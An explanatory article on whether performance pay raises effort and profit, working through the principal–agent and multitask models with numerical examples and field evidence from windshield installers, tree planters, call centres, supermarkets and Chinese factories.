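# Whether Performance Pay Works and Where It Fails

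## What performance pay is and what it is meant to do

Performance pay depends on a measure of a worker's, a team's or a firm's results. Its opposite, time-based pay, depends only on a schedule of hourly or weekly rates or an annual salary, as defined in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A look at incentive-based versus time-based pay in 2016* (2017). Employers adopt performance pay mainly to get more effort from their current workers and to attract more productive ones, two purposes that Gittleman describes in *Performance-related pay in the United States is becoming less prevalent* (2014).

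A manager considering performance pay wants to know whether tying pay to results will make people do more of what the organisation wants. Economists have tended to be optimistic that it will. Lazear (2018), in *Compensation and Incentives in the Workplace*, treats pay, incentives and productivity as inseparable. But an employer can pay only for what somebody has counted or judged, which is the measured result. This may differ a good deal from the intended result, which is what the employer actually wants, whether or not anyone can put a number on it.

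### The main forms

| Form | What triggers the payment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Each unit produced | A machinist earns 50 cents for every shirt she sews. |
| Commission | A share of each sale | An agent keeps 3% of the price of every policy he sells. |
| Threshold bonus | Reaching a set level | A branch manager receives $4,000 if yearly sales pass $1 million. |
| Team bonus | The results of a group | A warehouse crew splits a tenth of whatever it saves on breakages. |
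| Tournament | Rank against others | The best seller in each region wins $5,000. |
| Merit pay | A supervisor's rating | An analyst rated "excellent" gets a 4% rise instead of 2%. |
| Shares | The value of the firm | An engineer receives company stock that she may sell after three years. |

Employers often combine these forms, most commonly by adding one or two to a salary. Merit pay differs from the others because it depends on a subjective rating. The IZA World of Labor survey article *Performance-related pay and productivity* warns of prejudice and favouritism in such ratings, and adds that many firms combine them with objective measures for that reason. Employees paid in shares can lose money as well as gain it, and the losses tend to come when the firm is in trouble and their jobs are at risk.

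### How common it is

Estimates of how common performance pay is vary widely with what researchers count. Gittleman summarises work with Brooks Pierce, a fellow economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that used a broad definition including piece rates, commissions, bonuses and similar payments. By that definition, jobs with performance pay accounted for nearly two-fifths of all hours worked in the United States in early 2013, down from a peak of nearly half in 2001. The share was 67% in financial activities and 18% in leisure and hospitality, and performance pay had shifted over the years from low-wage towards high-wage jobs. Yet IZA World of Labor cites several American studies that mostly put coverage at 5–10% of employees.

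In Europe, according to the same article, the share of employees receiving performance pay rose from 19% in 2005 to 23% in 2015, with group and company-wide schemes growing fastest. Freeman, Lucifora and colleagues found that coverage was around 10–15% in some European countries but over 40% in Scandinavia and the United States.

For most people the sums are small. ADP Research's *The disappearing annual bonus* (2025) draws on payroll records for some 12 million American workers. Fewer than 40% of them received a bonus in 2024, against nearly 44% in 2021, and the median payout was $1,786. Bonuses made up about 3.5% of gross pay overall but 25% for people earning more than $250,000. (ADP left out commissions and stock options, so these figures miss some of the strongest incentives.)

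Not every bonus is performance pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What types of nonproduction bonuses are available to workers?*, 51% of private-industry workers had access to a "nonproduction" bonus in March 2026. That category includes holiday, referral and birthday payments, and by definition excludes bonuses that a formula ties directly to an individual's productivity. Only 6% of these private-industry workers had access to cash profit-sharing.

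The piece rate, economists' most common example of performance pay, has become rare in factories. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010), in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, trace the decline in the United States. Most factory workers earned piece rates in the late nineteenth century, but the share of manufacturing employees who did was 14% by the 1980s and below 5% by 2003. In shoemaking, it fell from 90% in the 1940s to under 25% by the late 1990s.

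They attribute this to changes in manufacturing. Factories now make more varied products, to tighter quality standards, and hold little stock. A worker on piece rates who stops to suggest an improvement loses income. Every new product needs a new rate, which the two sides must negotiate. And a plant that aims to make exactly what customers have ordered has little use for the extra units that a piece rate encourages. Group bonuses suit this kind of production better, and their use has grown.

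### Three meanings of "it works"

People who say performance pay works may mean that the measured result improves, that the intended result improves, or that employees become more motivated. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

The measured result is the easiest to check because the employer has to record it to pay people. A call centre that pays by the call will know within weeks whether its staff are handling more calls. The count doesn't show whether they are solving more of the customers' problems, and it also rises when customers have to ring back. Gibbons (2001) draws this distinction formally in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, using one symbol for the worker's total contribution and another for the measure on which a contract can pay. A bonus gives the worker a reason to raise the measure, but it helps the employer only to the extent that the same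 actions raise the contribution.

Measured performance can also fall while profit rises. Helper and colleagues studied plants at two companies that replaced piece rates with hourly pay or with gain-sharing (hourly pay plus a usually small bonus linked to the productivity of the plant or work group). Performance on easily observed tasks fell, so a manager who looked only at the piece count would have judged the change a failure, but performance on hard-to-observe tasks improved, and so did profitability. The companies were overhauling production at the same time, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the new pay.

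The claim about motivation is the hardest to establish, partly because the word has two meanings. In one sense, a person who works harder for a bonus is more motivated by definition. But people usually worry about intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do a task for its own sake or because it seems right, apart from any payment. Output figures cannot show whether it has changed. If output rises under a bonus, people may be responding to the money, whether they like the work less or as much as before. Output may also rise because faster workers join and slower ones leave, even if nobody's motivation changes.

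A fall in performance is nearly as ambiguous. *When Bonuses Backfire* (Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2023) reports an experiment with 346 apprentices in a German retail chain, some of whom were randomly chosen to be offered a bonus for months of perfect attendance. Absence rose by around 50% among those offered money, or more than five days per person a year. The bonus might have made staying away feel less wrong, suggested that everyone did it, or lowered the apprentices' regard for their employer. The absence records could not distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers ran a survey after the experiment ended. Apprentices who had been offered money reported less guilt about missing work when they were not sick, and a weaker sense that their contract obliged them always to come. Such self-reports are imperfect, but they provide some evidence about motives.

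### The basic model

Economists usually explain how performance pay raises effort with the principal–agent model, in which an employer (the principal) wants work from an employee (the agent) but cannot observe the employee's effort. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the general version, and Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 4*, work through the simple case below.

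Let e be the worker's effort, counted from whatever the worker would do on salary alone. The measured result m is effort plus luck, where luck averages zero and has variance σ². Pay is

s + b·m

where s is the salary and b is the rate, the amount the worker receives for each extra unit of m. Each unit is worth 1 to the employer, so b is also the worker's share of the value created.

Effort has a cost to the worker, in tiredness or lost leisure, which the model puts at c·e²/2. The square means that every further bit of effort is harder than the last: at effort e, the next small unit costs c·e. That same unit brings in b. The worker therefore goes on adding effort while b is greater than c·e and stops when they are equal, which gives

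e = b/c

The salary, s, does not appear in this result because a higher salary makes the job more attractive but does not change the reward for one more unit of effort.

Suppose the employer measures a salesperson's results in thousands of dollars of profit a month, and c is 0.5. If b is 0.5, the salesperson keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar, chooses e = 0.5/0.5 = 1, and brings in an extra $1,000 a month. If b is 1, the extra profit is $2,000 a month.

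If luck played no part, a rate of 1 would be best, because the worker would then weigh the full value of effort against the whole burden of making it. The employer would take its gain as a fixed sum, by paying a lower salary or charging the worker a fee, much as a taxi owner charges rent to a driver who keeps the fares.

But luck does play a part, and most people dislike an income that jumps about for reasons beyond their control. Under this scheme pay has a variance of b²σ². The model converts that into a money cost to the worker of r·b²σ²/2, where r stands for how strongly the worker dislikes risk. A worker who can go elsewhere will not take on extra effort and extra risk for nothing, so the employer ends up covering both costs, in salary or in bonus. The best rate is the one that leaves the most after paying for them. With e = b/c, what is left is

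b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²σ²/2

The terms are the value of the extra effort, the cost of that effort and the cost of the risk. Raising b slightly changes the total by 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ². At the best rate this change is zero, and rearranging gives

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

Suppose luck gives the salesperson's monthly results a standard deviation of $2,000, so that σ² is 4 when results are measured in thousands of dollars, and suppose r is 0.5. Then r·c·σ² is 1 and the best rate is one half.

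| Rate b | Extra profit | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 | $500 | $62.50 | $62.50 | $375 |
| 0.50 | $1,000 | $250 | $250 | $500 |
| 0.75 | $1,500 | $562.50 | $562.50 | $375 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

Extra profit rises all the way down the table, but the net gain from the scheme peaks halfway. At a rate of 1, the cost of effort and risk equals the extra profit, so there is no net gain. An employer who judged the scheme by sales alone would set the rate too high.

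The best rate falls to 0.2 if the standard deviation of luck doubles from $2,000 to $4,000, and rises to 0.8 if a better measure halves it to $1,000. Rates should also be lower for workers who are more averse to risk, and for jobs in which extra effort quickly becomes harder, because a higher rate draws out little more effort there. No employer knows r or c precisely, so the formula is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a rate than for calculating it exactly.

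Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the formula implies. In *The incentive effect of bonuses on firm performance*, Reizer (2025) used records of Hungarian firms from 2003 to 2018 and found that about 55% of workers received bonuses at firms with very stable revenue, but only 40% at firms with the most volatile revenue. The difference is in the predicted direction, but this is not a clean test, because swings in a firm's revenue are only a rough stand-in for the luck in one person's results, and a firm with erratic revenue may have less cash for bonuses. Reizer also concludes that some firms pay bonuses for reasons other than incentives, such as keeping staff from leaving or making it easier to cut pay in a bad year.

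### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes a single task, but most jobs have several that compete for the same hours. It also assumes that the measure, m, captures everything the employer cares about, although luck may affect it too. Steven Kerr's well-known 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", collected cases in which organisations rewarded the wrong thing. Gibbons admits that the classic model "cannot even express Kerr's title", because in it A and B are the same.

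Most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström points out. If money were their only motive, as the basic theory of performance pay assumes, they would do no more than the minimum. But firms have other ways to direct their work, including job design, rules about how people spend their time, and the prospect of promotion. People also have their own reasons to work.

The model can include those reasons if we add a term v, the value that the worker places on a unit of effort apart from any payment. Effort becomes (b + v)/c. Suppose the salesperson starts on salary alone with v at 0.3, and produces $600 a month of extra profit out of pride in the work. The employer then introduces a rate of 0.5, which weakens that pride and lowers v to 0.1. Effort is now 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and extra profit doubles to $1,200 even though intrinsic motivation has fallen by two-thirds. If v had stayed at 0.3, extra profit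 would have been $1,600.

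## Estimating how much output will rise

Managers cannot use the basic model to forecast the gain from a particular scheme because they do not know the model's inputs precisely. They can start instead from a base rate, which is the gain other employers got from a similar change. That gain combines an effort effect, the change in output from the same people working differently, and a selection effect, the change from different people joining, staying or leaving because of the scheme. A firm that rarely hires may get the effort effect without much of the selection effect, so it helps to estimate the two separately.

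### Windshields

The best-known estimate comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In the early 1990s a new computer system showed the company that its installers were fitting an average of only 2.5 pieces of glass a day, although a windshield took less than an hour. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000) describes the causes. Some installers did not try very hard. Others lost time to bad directions or absent customers, and on 10–20% of jobs the warehouse had supplied the wrong part. Some managers also divided jobs equally instead of sending more to the fastest workers. An installer with a reason to work faster could reduce several of these problems, for example by checking the glass before driving off.

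During 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers in stages from hourly wages to a piece rate that averaged about $20 per unit. It also guaranteed them roughly their old wage, about $11 an hour, in any week when their piece-rate earnings fell below that amount. Safelite had originally planned to cut the guarantee by about 30% after twelve weeks. Many installers ended up on the guarantee, so installing one more windshield did not raise their pay for the week unless it pushed their piece-rate earnings above the guaranteed amount.

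*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) uses the company's records on 3,707 installers over 19 months. The installers fitted 2.69 units a day in months on hourly pay and 3.23 in months on piece rates, a rise of 20%. But demand for car glass varies with the weather and the season, and once Lazear allowed for month and year, the estimated gain was 36%. In the version published in 2000, the estimate is 44%. Most of the difference arises because the 1996 regression measures the change in the logarithm of output, and a change of 0.36 in the logarithm is a rise of 43%.

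To isolate the effect of effort, Lazear gave each installer a separate baseline, so the regression compared each person's output on piece rates only with their own output on hourly pay. This lowered the coefficient from 0.36 to 0.20, and a coefficient of 0.20 means a 22% gain in output. So a little over half of the total gain came from the same people installing more glass. Selection accounts for much, but perhaps not all, of the remainder. If Safelite moved its better installers to piece rates first, they contributed more of the piece-rate months, which would have raised average output in those months even if no individual's output had changed.

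After the switch from hourly pay to a piece rate, turnover rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month, a fifth of its usual rate, among everyone except the most productive installers. In theory, the scheme should have attracted and kept fast workers without driving slow ones away, because it paid fast installers for their extra output, which hourly pay had not done, while the guarantee protected slow installers' income. Lazear suggests that slower installers may have expected tougher times, or that the company had lost patience with people who always needed the guarantee.

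The evidence that Safelite also hired better people is thin. Installers who joined after the change averaged 3.00 units a day on piece rates, compared with 3.17 for those who joined earlier, and Lazear infers that the newcomers were more able only after adjusting for their shorter experience. The sick leave records are clearer. Individual installers took about as much sick leave as before, but paid sick hours fell by almost 60% because people who took less leave had replaced those who took a lot.

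A new scheme can also create enthusiasm that soon wears off. At Safelite, the output gain grew from about a third at the switch to piece rates to more than 70% a year later. That estimate combines individual improvement with the departure of slower workers, but it shows no sign of the gain fading.

### What each windshield cost

An increase in output is worth having only if pay rises by less than output does. All the figures below come from the 1996 paper, with its logarithms converted to percentages.

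| | Output per day | Pay per day | Labour cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | +43% | +7% | −25% |
| Same installer before and after | +22% | +10% | −10% |

The last column divides the change in pay by the change in output. The result, 1.07/1.43, is about 0.75, which means pay per unit fell by about a quarter. The company's raw averages show a fall of 21%, from $44.48 to $35.23 a unit, but they aren't adjusted for month or year. The second row is the better guide for a firm that expects to keep its current staff. Such a firm would save 10% per unit, because individual installers received about half of the return on their own extra output.

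These figures leave out the cost of measuring output. Safelite had already bought the computer system to manage stock and speed up installations, so a firm that had to build one would save less. Lazear calls the company a single data point, and one where the case for piece rates was unusually strong. Output was easy to count, and managers could trace a badly fitted windshield to the worker who had installed it. The study was also not an experiment. New managers had arrived before the pay changed, and the phased introduction only partly separates the effects of their other reforms from those of the piece rate.

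### Trees

Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, found a similar effort effect in a randomised experiment at a British Columbia firm that normally paid its planters by the tree. He chose nine planters at random and divided each of three blocks of land into two parts, one for piece rates and one for a fixed daily wage. Each planter worked equal numbers of days under the two systems, in random order. The planters did not know they were in an experiment, and the firm told them that it had not yet agreed a price for some of the land.

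Nine tree planters averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. The average gain across the three planting blocks was 20%. Because the same people worked under both systems, none of the gain came from piece rates attracting more productive workers. But all nine had chosen to work for a firm that paid by the tree, and people who prefer a steady wage might respond less.

The gains varied widely around the average. One planter planted 40% more on piece rates, and another less than 2% more. The gain was 31% on one block but only 8% on the block where planting was slowest. This fits the model, which predicts that the same incentive leads to fewer extra trees where each one takes more effort to plant.

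Labour cost 18.6 cents a tree on piece rates, 13% less than the 21.4 cents on fixed wages. Shearer warns that this comparison overstates the saving from piece rates. Planters on a fixed wage worked less hard, so in a permanent scheme they would have accepted lower pay. After he allowed for that, fixed wages raised the cost per tree by only 2.7%. If a firm has to pay workers for the extra effort, piece rates can raise output by a fifth but save very little money.

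### Separating selection from effort

Lazear measured effort and inferred selection from the remainder. An experiment can separate the two directly by changing pay at two different times, as Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) did in *Money or Monitoring* at a Chinese electric car maker. They studied a signing bonus, which was not performance pay because it did not depend on results, but an employer could use the same design to test a piece rate.

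The factory offered jobs to 328 applicants who had passed their interviews. It offered a randomly chosen third of them a signing bonus of 1,600 yuan, nearly half a month's pay, to be paid after the first month. A month later, the researchers gave the same sum as a surprise to a random half of those who had joined on standard terms and were still there. Because the surprise bonus came after people had joined, it could affect only how they behaved in the job, while the signing bonus could also affect who took it.

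The signing bonus raised the acceptance rate by 10.6 percentage points, from 68%. Recruits with and without the offer had similar schooling, experience and interview scores, so the bonus did not bring in visibly better people. Both bonuses reduced quitting and lengthened working hours, by 16–21 hours a month for the signing bonus and 30–33 for the surprise bonus. Neither improved the performance scores that team managers gave.

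By the time the surprise bonus arrived, most of the people who disliked production-line work had left, so the two groups were no longer alike. The larger effect of the surprise therefore does not mean that the signing bonus attracted worse workers. Workers also had to repay either bonus if they left before the end of the year, which gave them a reason to stay. According to Cai and colleagues, the savings on turnover and the value of the longer hours far exceeded the cost. A company would call that a success if it was short of people, but not if it wanted better work.

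The factory mentioned the bonus only after interviewing applicants, so the experiment could not show whether a better offer in the advertisement would have attracted different people.

### When the average gain is zero

Windshields and trees are easy to count, and each is one worker's output. *Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) studied a harder case, a telephone company's call centre in the Netherlands that wanted better service. Until 2011 its agents received an annual bonus based on their team leader's appraisal. The company then introduced a quarterly bonus of up to 12% of wages for agents whose customers said in follow-up surveys that they were likely to recommend the company. Agents on probation, on agency contracts or with short hours instead received a bonus based on their department's score, and served as the comparison group.

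Individual bonuses had no measurable effect on service quality on average. Calls became about 25 seconds longer, on a typical length of five and a half minutes, though the bonus did not reward call length. But when Clemens and Sauermann split the 388 agents at the median of their earlier performance, the more skilled half improved their service scores by about 11%, with no significant change in call length. The less skilled half took longer on each call without improving their scores. Agents earned a bonus only if they reached a set score, and for weaker agents the money was probably not worth the effort.

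This average of zero has a margin of error wide enough to include a gain of 6 or 7%. The comparison group also had a bonus, so the study measures the benefit of strengthening incentives, which should be smaller than the benefit of introducing them where there were none.

An experiment at a German supermarket chain gives a much more precise estimate of zero effect. Vogelsang (2020), in *Management Practices and Employee Performance*, reports two experiments he ran there with Kathrin Manthei and Dirk Sliwka. In the first, 25 of 49 district managers could earn €100 a month for each percentage point by which they raised the average amount customers spent per visit, after adjustment for national trends and their own earlier growth. Sales per customer did not change, even when the company tripled the rate in the third and last month.

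The district managers said they could do little without the store managers, so a year later the researchers offered store managers the bonus, at €125 a point. They paid half of these managers based on a simple comparison with the same month of the previous year, in case the original formula had been too complicated. Neither version worked. The range of plausible effects ended at a gain of roughly 1%, so the data were precise enough to rule out a useful improvement. The store managers still collected an average of €108 a month, because spending per customer rises in some stores with or without a bonus.

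Head office decided the layout of the stores and where most goods went, which left managers few ways to affect sales. Many managers also said they had already done what they could. One told the researchers that "a further increase was simply impossible". This suggested that people who have spent years learning how to run a particular store have already made the improvements that a bonus might have prompted. When the researchers went back to the data, they found gains only in stores with little accumulated experience, judged by the age of the store and the age and tenure of its manager. They formed this explanation after seeing the overall result, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the bonus had no effect overall.

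Evidence from new fruit pickers is consistent with the idea that incentives do most for people who still have something to learn. IZA's *Incentivizing learning-by-doing* (2019) summarises research by Graff Zivin, Kahn and Neidell on a farm that paid blueberry pickers a bonus for reaching a daily target but gave grape pickers a target without a bonus. Over their first ten days, new blueberry pickers became 15 percentage points more likely to reach the target, while grape pickers hardly improved. However, the two crops may simply differ in how quickly people learn to pick them.

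### Unfamiliar problems

Much modern work is non-routine and has no units of output to count, and human-resources specialists disagree widely about how a bonus affects it. For *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2018) asked a group of these specialists to predict how many of 100 teams would do better on such a task if offered money. The median answer was 40, but a fifth said 20 or fewer and another fifth said 60 or more.

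Researchers ran several experiments with more than 5,000 participants at an escape room in Munich, where teams have an hour to solve a chain of puzzles and get out. They offered some teams about €10 per person for finishing within 45 minutes. The bonus more than doubled the likelihood of finishing in that time, both for paying customers, who had come for fun and did not know they were in an experiment, and for students hired to play, who presumably cared less about the game.

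The researchers tested whether the demanding target, rather than the money, had spurred the teams on. They told some teams that finishing within 45 minutes was a sign of excellent performance, but offered them no payment, and they gave others the bonus for merely finishing within the hour. Performance improved with the money, whichever target came with it. Teams on a bonus also showed more demand for a leader. In a further experiment with 281 teams, simply prompting teams to choose a leader improved results by about as much as the bonus had. An employer might get part of the gain from better organisation, without paying bonuses.

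Experience increased the effect here but seemed to remove it in the supermarkets. The two findings are compatible because people who had played before knew how to turn effort into progress but faced an unfamiliar room, while the store managers faced the same store every day. The effect probably depends on whether people know how to do better and still have improvements left to make.

Still, an escape room offers favorable conditions for incentives, because the goal is clear, the clock measures performance exactly and the work is over in an hour. A product-design team may work for months before anyone can tell whether it has done well, and the experiment gives little idea of how a bonus would work over that time.

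### Averages across many studies

Researchers pool studies in meta-analyses because it is easy to pick a single study for its result. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) combined 146 studies with nearly 32,000 participants and found that individual incentives had an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations. This means a typical person with an incentive did better than about 63% of people without one.

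The effect was slightly larger in the field (0.34) than in the laboratory (0.29). It was smaller for less complex tasks (0.19), which is evidence against the common view that money works mainly on dull, simple jobs. It was also larger for measures of quality (0.39) than of quantity (0.28). But these averages group studies by the kind of performance they measured, so they don't show what happens to quality when pay depends on something else, such as quantity.

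Shaw and Gupta (2015), in *Let the evidence speak again!*, reviewed the meta-analyses since 1998 and concluded that incentives are more effective than people had thought. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, concluded nearly the opposite. They gathered 1,568 estimates from economics experiments and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to report striking results and omit dull ones. After the correction, the effect was zero or tiny in field experiments, whatever the task or the size of the reward, and positive but weak in the laboratory.

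This kind of correction has to estimate what the missing studies would have shown, so it depends on assumptions about how results go missing. The result is also an average across very different settings, and a low average does not overturn a careful measurement of tree planters. But it is a good reason to distrust a forecast copied from the most famous successes. A manager whose workplace does not closely resemble Safelite should start from a figure much closer to zero.

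Effects reported in standard deviations can also mislead readers who want a percentage. The simple rise of 20% in output at Safelite was about 0.4 standard deviations, because output varied greatly between installers. In a German bakery chain that Vogelsang cites, a team bonus had a similar effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but sales rose by only 3%. Multiplying a pooled estimate by a workplace's standard deviation of output, as a percentage of its average output, gives the percentage gain. If that standard deviation is 15% of the average, an effect of 0.3 means a gain of 4.5%.

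### Making a forecast

The ranges below are rough starting points for the effort effect, to adjust for the workplace in question.

| Conditions | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| One person's output is easy to count and largely under that person's control; there is obvious slack; every extra unit adds to pay | 15–25% |
| The result depends partly on customers, colleagues or head office, but staff can still see ways to improve it | 0–5% |
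| Staff have already made the improvements open to them, or cannot realistically reach the level that triggers payment | None |
| The problems are new, the goal is clear and people know how extra effort would help | Possibly large, but the best evidence comes from one-hour tasks |

Most workplaces have people in more than one of these positions. Suppose a repair firm has 100 technicians with similar output. Forty have slack in their day and would earn more from every extra job, while the other sixty already work near their limit or have to wait for parts. If the forty raise their output by 20%, as Shearer's planters did, the firm's output rises by 8%.

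Whether the extra output is profitable depends on how much the scheme adds to wages. If output rises by 8% and the average technician's pay by 5%, labour cost per job falls by nearly 3% (1.05/1.08). If only twenty technicians respond, output rises by 4% and, with the same pay rise, labour cost per job increases by about 1%.

The selection effect is harder to predict, and the estimate for the first year should not include it. It grows only as people leave and join, so it builds slowly where turnover is low. Good workers must also be able to earn noticeably more than they would elsewhere. If competing firms already pay by the job, the fastest technicians have little reason to move.

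## Choosing what to measure

A forecast of extra output is useful only if the scheme counts the output the employer wants. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, an update of his 1975 article) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers who complained when they were paid too little often kept quiet when they were paid too much. Staff often could not tell from a doctor's statement which of two operations a patient had had. Writing to ask would have hurt their record on another measure, the share of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the office rule, which was to pay when in doubt.

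The company also gave annual rises of 5% to outstanding staff, 4% to almost everyone else and 3% to people guilty of gross negligence, so careful work made little difference to pay. Anyone who was late or absent three times in six months lost the whole rise, so the company got attendance rather than the performance it hoped for.

Kerr found the same pattern beyond offices. Universities hope for good teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research. American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once they had won it, while those in Vietnam went home when their tour ended, whatever happened in the war, and so had less reason to obey a dangerous order. In 1995 he added a case from Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993,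 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees may not have caused all those verdicts, since people may start such proceedings mainly when the case is clear.

Some of these mismatches may be deliberate. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A university that needs both research and teaching might sensibly pay for research and rely on professional pride for teaching. That works only if academics who are paid for research still have enough time for teaching and take enough pride in it.

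The insurer's choice of measure was understandable. In an office where nobody's rating depended on complaints, a section with few complaints would probably be paying claims correctly. Once ratings did depend on complaints, staff had a reason to find other ways of avoiding them, and overpaying was the easiest. A measure's past record shows how well it tracked the intended result when people had no reason to pursue the measure itself. Paying for the measure changes what people do, so it may no longer track that result.

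### When part of the job goes unmeasured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this should make an employer pay less for results, or nothing. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The job has several parts, and the employer values all of them.
2. The employer can measure only some of them well enough to pay for them.
3. People do some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of pride, interest or boredom.
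4. Effort on one part makes effort on the others more costly, because time and attention are limited.

Paying for the measured part of a job therefore draws effort away from the rest. The employer cannot pay for the unmeasured part, so the only way to protect it through pay is to offer less for the measured part. The best rate is lower than the one-task model implies, and it can be zero even if the measure is perfectly accurate and the worker does not mind risk.

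The third premise is easy to overlook, but if people on a salary did no unmeasured work, there would be none for a bonus to displace. The fourth premise can also fail when doing one part of the job makes another easier. A bonus for the first part then improves both, and the employer should pay a higher rate than if the tasks were unrelated.

Suppose a salesperson divides her effort between winning new customers, x, and looking after existing ones, y. Her company can count new sales but cannot tell which repeat orders came from her visits. Her effort costs her

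x²/2 + y²/2 + xy/2 − 1.2x − 1.2y

The squared terms work as in the one-task model. The xy term represents the fourth premise, that doing more of one task makes the other more tiring. The last two terms represent her satisfaction from the work itself.

The company pays her a rate b on new sales. One more small unit of x costs her x + y/2 − 1.2, and she stops when that equals b. One more unit of y costs y + x/2 − 1.2, and she stops when that reaches zero, because nobody pays her for it. Solving the two equations gives

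x = 0.4·2 + 4b/3 and y = 0.4·2 − 2b/3

so on salary alone she puts 0.8 into each task. Let a unit of x bring in $1,000 of profit a month and a unit of y $2,000, and leave luck out of it.

| Rate b | Profit from new customers | Profit from existing customers | Total profit | Cost of extra effort | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |
| 0.3 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 | $60 | $2,340 |
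| 0.6 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 | $240 | $2,160 |
| 0.9 | $2,000 | $400 | $2,400 | $540 | $1,860 |

The sales report would show new business growing by 150%, but total profit would not change. The salesperson would also work harder, and the company would eventually have to pay for that effort.

The best rate depends on what the neglected work is worth. Let a unit of y be worth w thousand dollars. A small rise in b adds 4/3 as much to x, and each added unit is worth 1 but costs her b. It also takes 2/3 as much from y, at a loss of w per unit. The gain and the loss balance when 4(1 − b)/3 = 2w/3, or

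b = 1 − w/2

The best commission is 0 at w = 2 and 1/2 at w = 1. If existing customers brought in nothing, the best commission would be 1, as in the one-task model without luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder in a hurry would skimp on courtesy, advice and attention to detail, which are hard to specify in a contract. Commercial buyers often do offer such bonuses, because their buildings are more standardised and they can check the quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that there may be another reason, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and every change would disrupt the deadline.

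They see the same logic in fast food. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants, doing much the same job, typically had no explicit incentive. A manager who neglected the restaurant's long-term value to raise this month's sales would leave the company with the loss, which a franchisee would bear personally.

### Precise measures that mislead

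In the basic model, luck is the only flaw a measure can have, so the most precise measure is always best. The economist George Baker challenged this in 1992, arguing that a measure's value depends on whether the actions that raise it also raise the intended result.

Suppose a help desk's technicians can close a ticket by repairing the fault or by restarting the machine, which hides the fault for a day. On salary they do only repairs, so the number of tickets closed equals the number of faults repaired. The company then starts paying a rate b for each ticket. A unit of extra repairs is worth $1,000 a month, and restarts are worth nothing. The effort of doing x units of either costs x²/2, in thousands of dollars a month. Technicians now do b units of each. The company gains b from the repairs, but the effort costs b², half of it wasted on restarts. The best rate is a half, which leaves a net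 gain of $250 a month.

The company could instead ask customers a week later whether the fault has gone. Restarts don't improve this score, but few customers reply, so it depends heavily on luck. If the basic model's risk term, r·σ², is 0.5, the best rate is two-thirds and the net gain is $333. That is more than the exact ticket count yields, and the two would be equal if the variance of the luck doubled. Yet a manager who looked only at records from the salaried period would have chosen the ticket count, because it had tracked repairs perfectly.

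### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

This theory is hard to test because researchers can usually observe unrewarded quality only where the employer can too, and workers who know their employer can observe it have a reason to keep quality up. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied five firms in Fujian province that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. They chose simple jobs, such as packaging, where the firms inspected no more than 5% of the goods and could not trace a fault to a worker. The researchers then hired inspectors who secretly checked everything that 126 workers made and recorded who had made each mistake.

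After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day with only a letter of encouragement, in random order. The bonus paid for each unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. Workers produced about 16% more per hour with the bonus than with the letter alone.

They also made more mistakes. The average defect rate, the share of possible mistakes that workers made, was 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. At those rates, workers who made 12 mistakes in 1,000 opportunities on the letter day would make nearly 19 in 1,160 on the bonus day. In regressions that compare workers with themselves, the rise in the defect rate was much higher, at 72%. But the regressions use logarithms, and a quarter of the hourly records had zero defects, which has no logarithm. The researchers had to add a tiny number to every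 record, which makes the size of the effect less reliable than its direction.

The letter raised output by about 9% and, in the same regressions, did not raise defects. So these workers could speed up somewhat without becoming careless, and the bonus seems to have changed what they focused on as well as how fast they worked.

Output net of defects still rose under the bonus. Whether the extra output was worth the extra defects depends on the product, since a badly packed clock matters less than an alarm that fails. The bonus raised pay by roughly 40% and output by 16%, so labour cost per unit would have risen by about a fifth even if quality had held.

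The results differed sharply by how workers were normally paid. Among those on hourly wages, the bonus raised output by 29% and roughly doubled the defect rate. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not change measurably. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already near their limit, so the bonus could do little to make them faster or less careful. This should not reassure a firm that already uses piece rates because, according to the theory, it would have lost quality when it first introduced them, before any inspections began. The experiment cannot settle whether this happened, because the two groups worked in different factories on different tasks.

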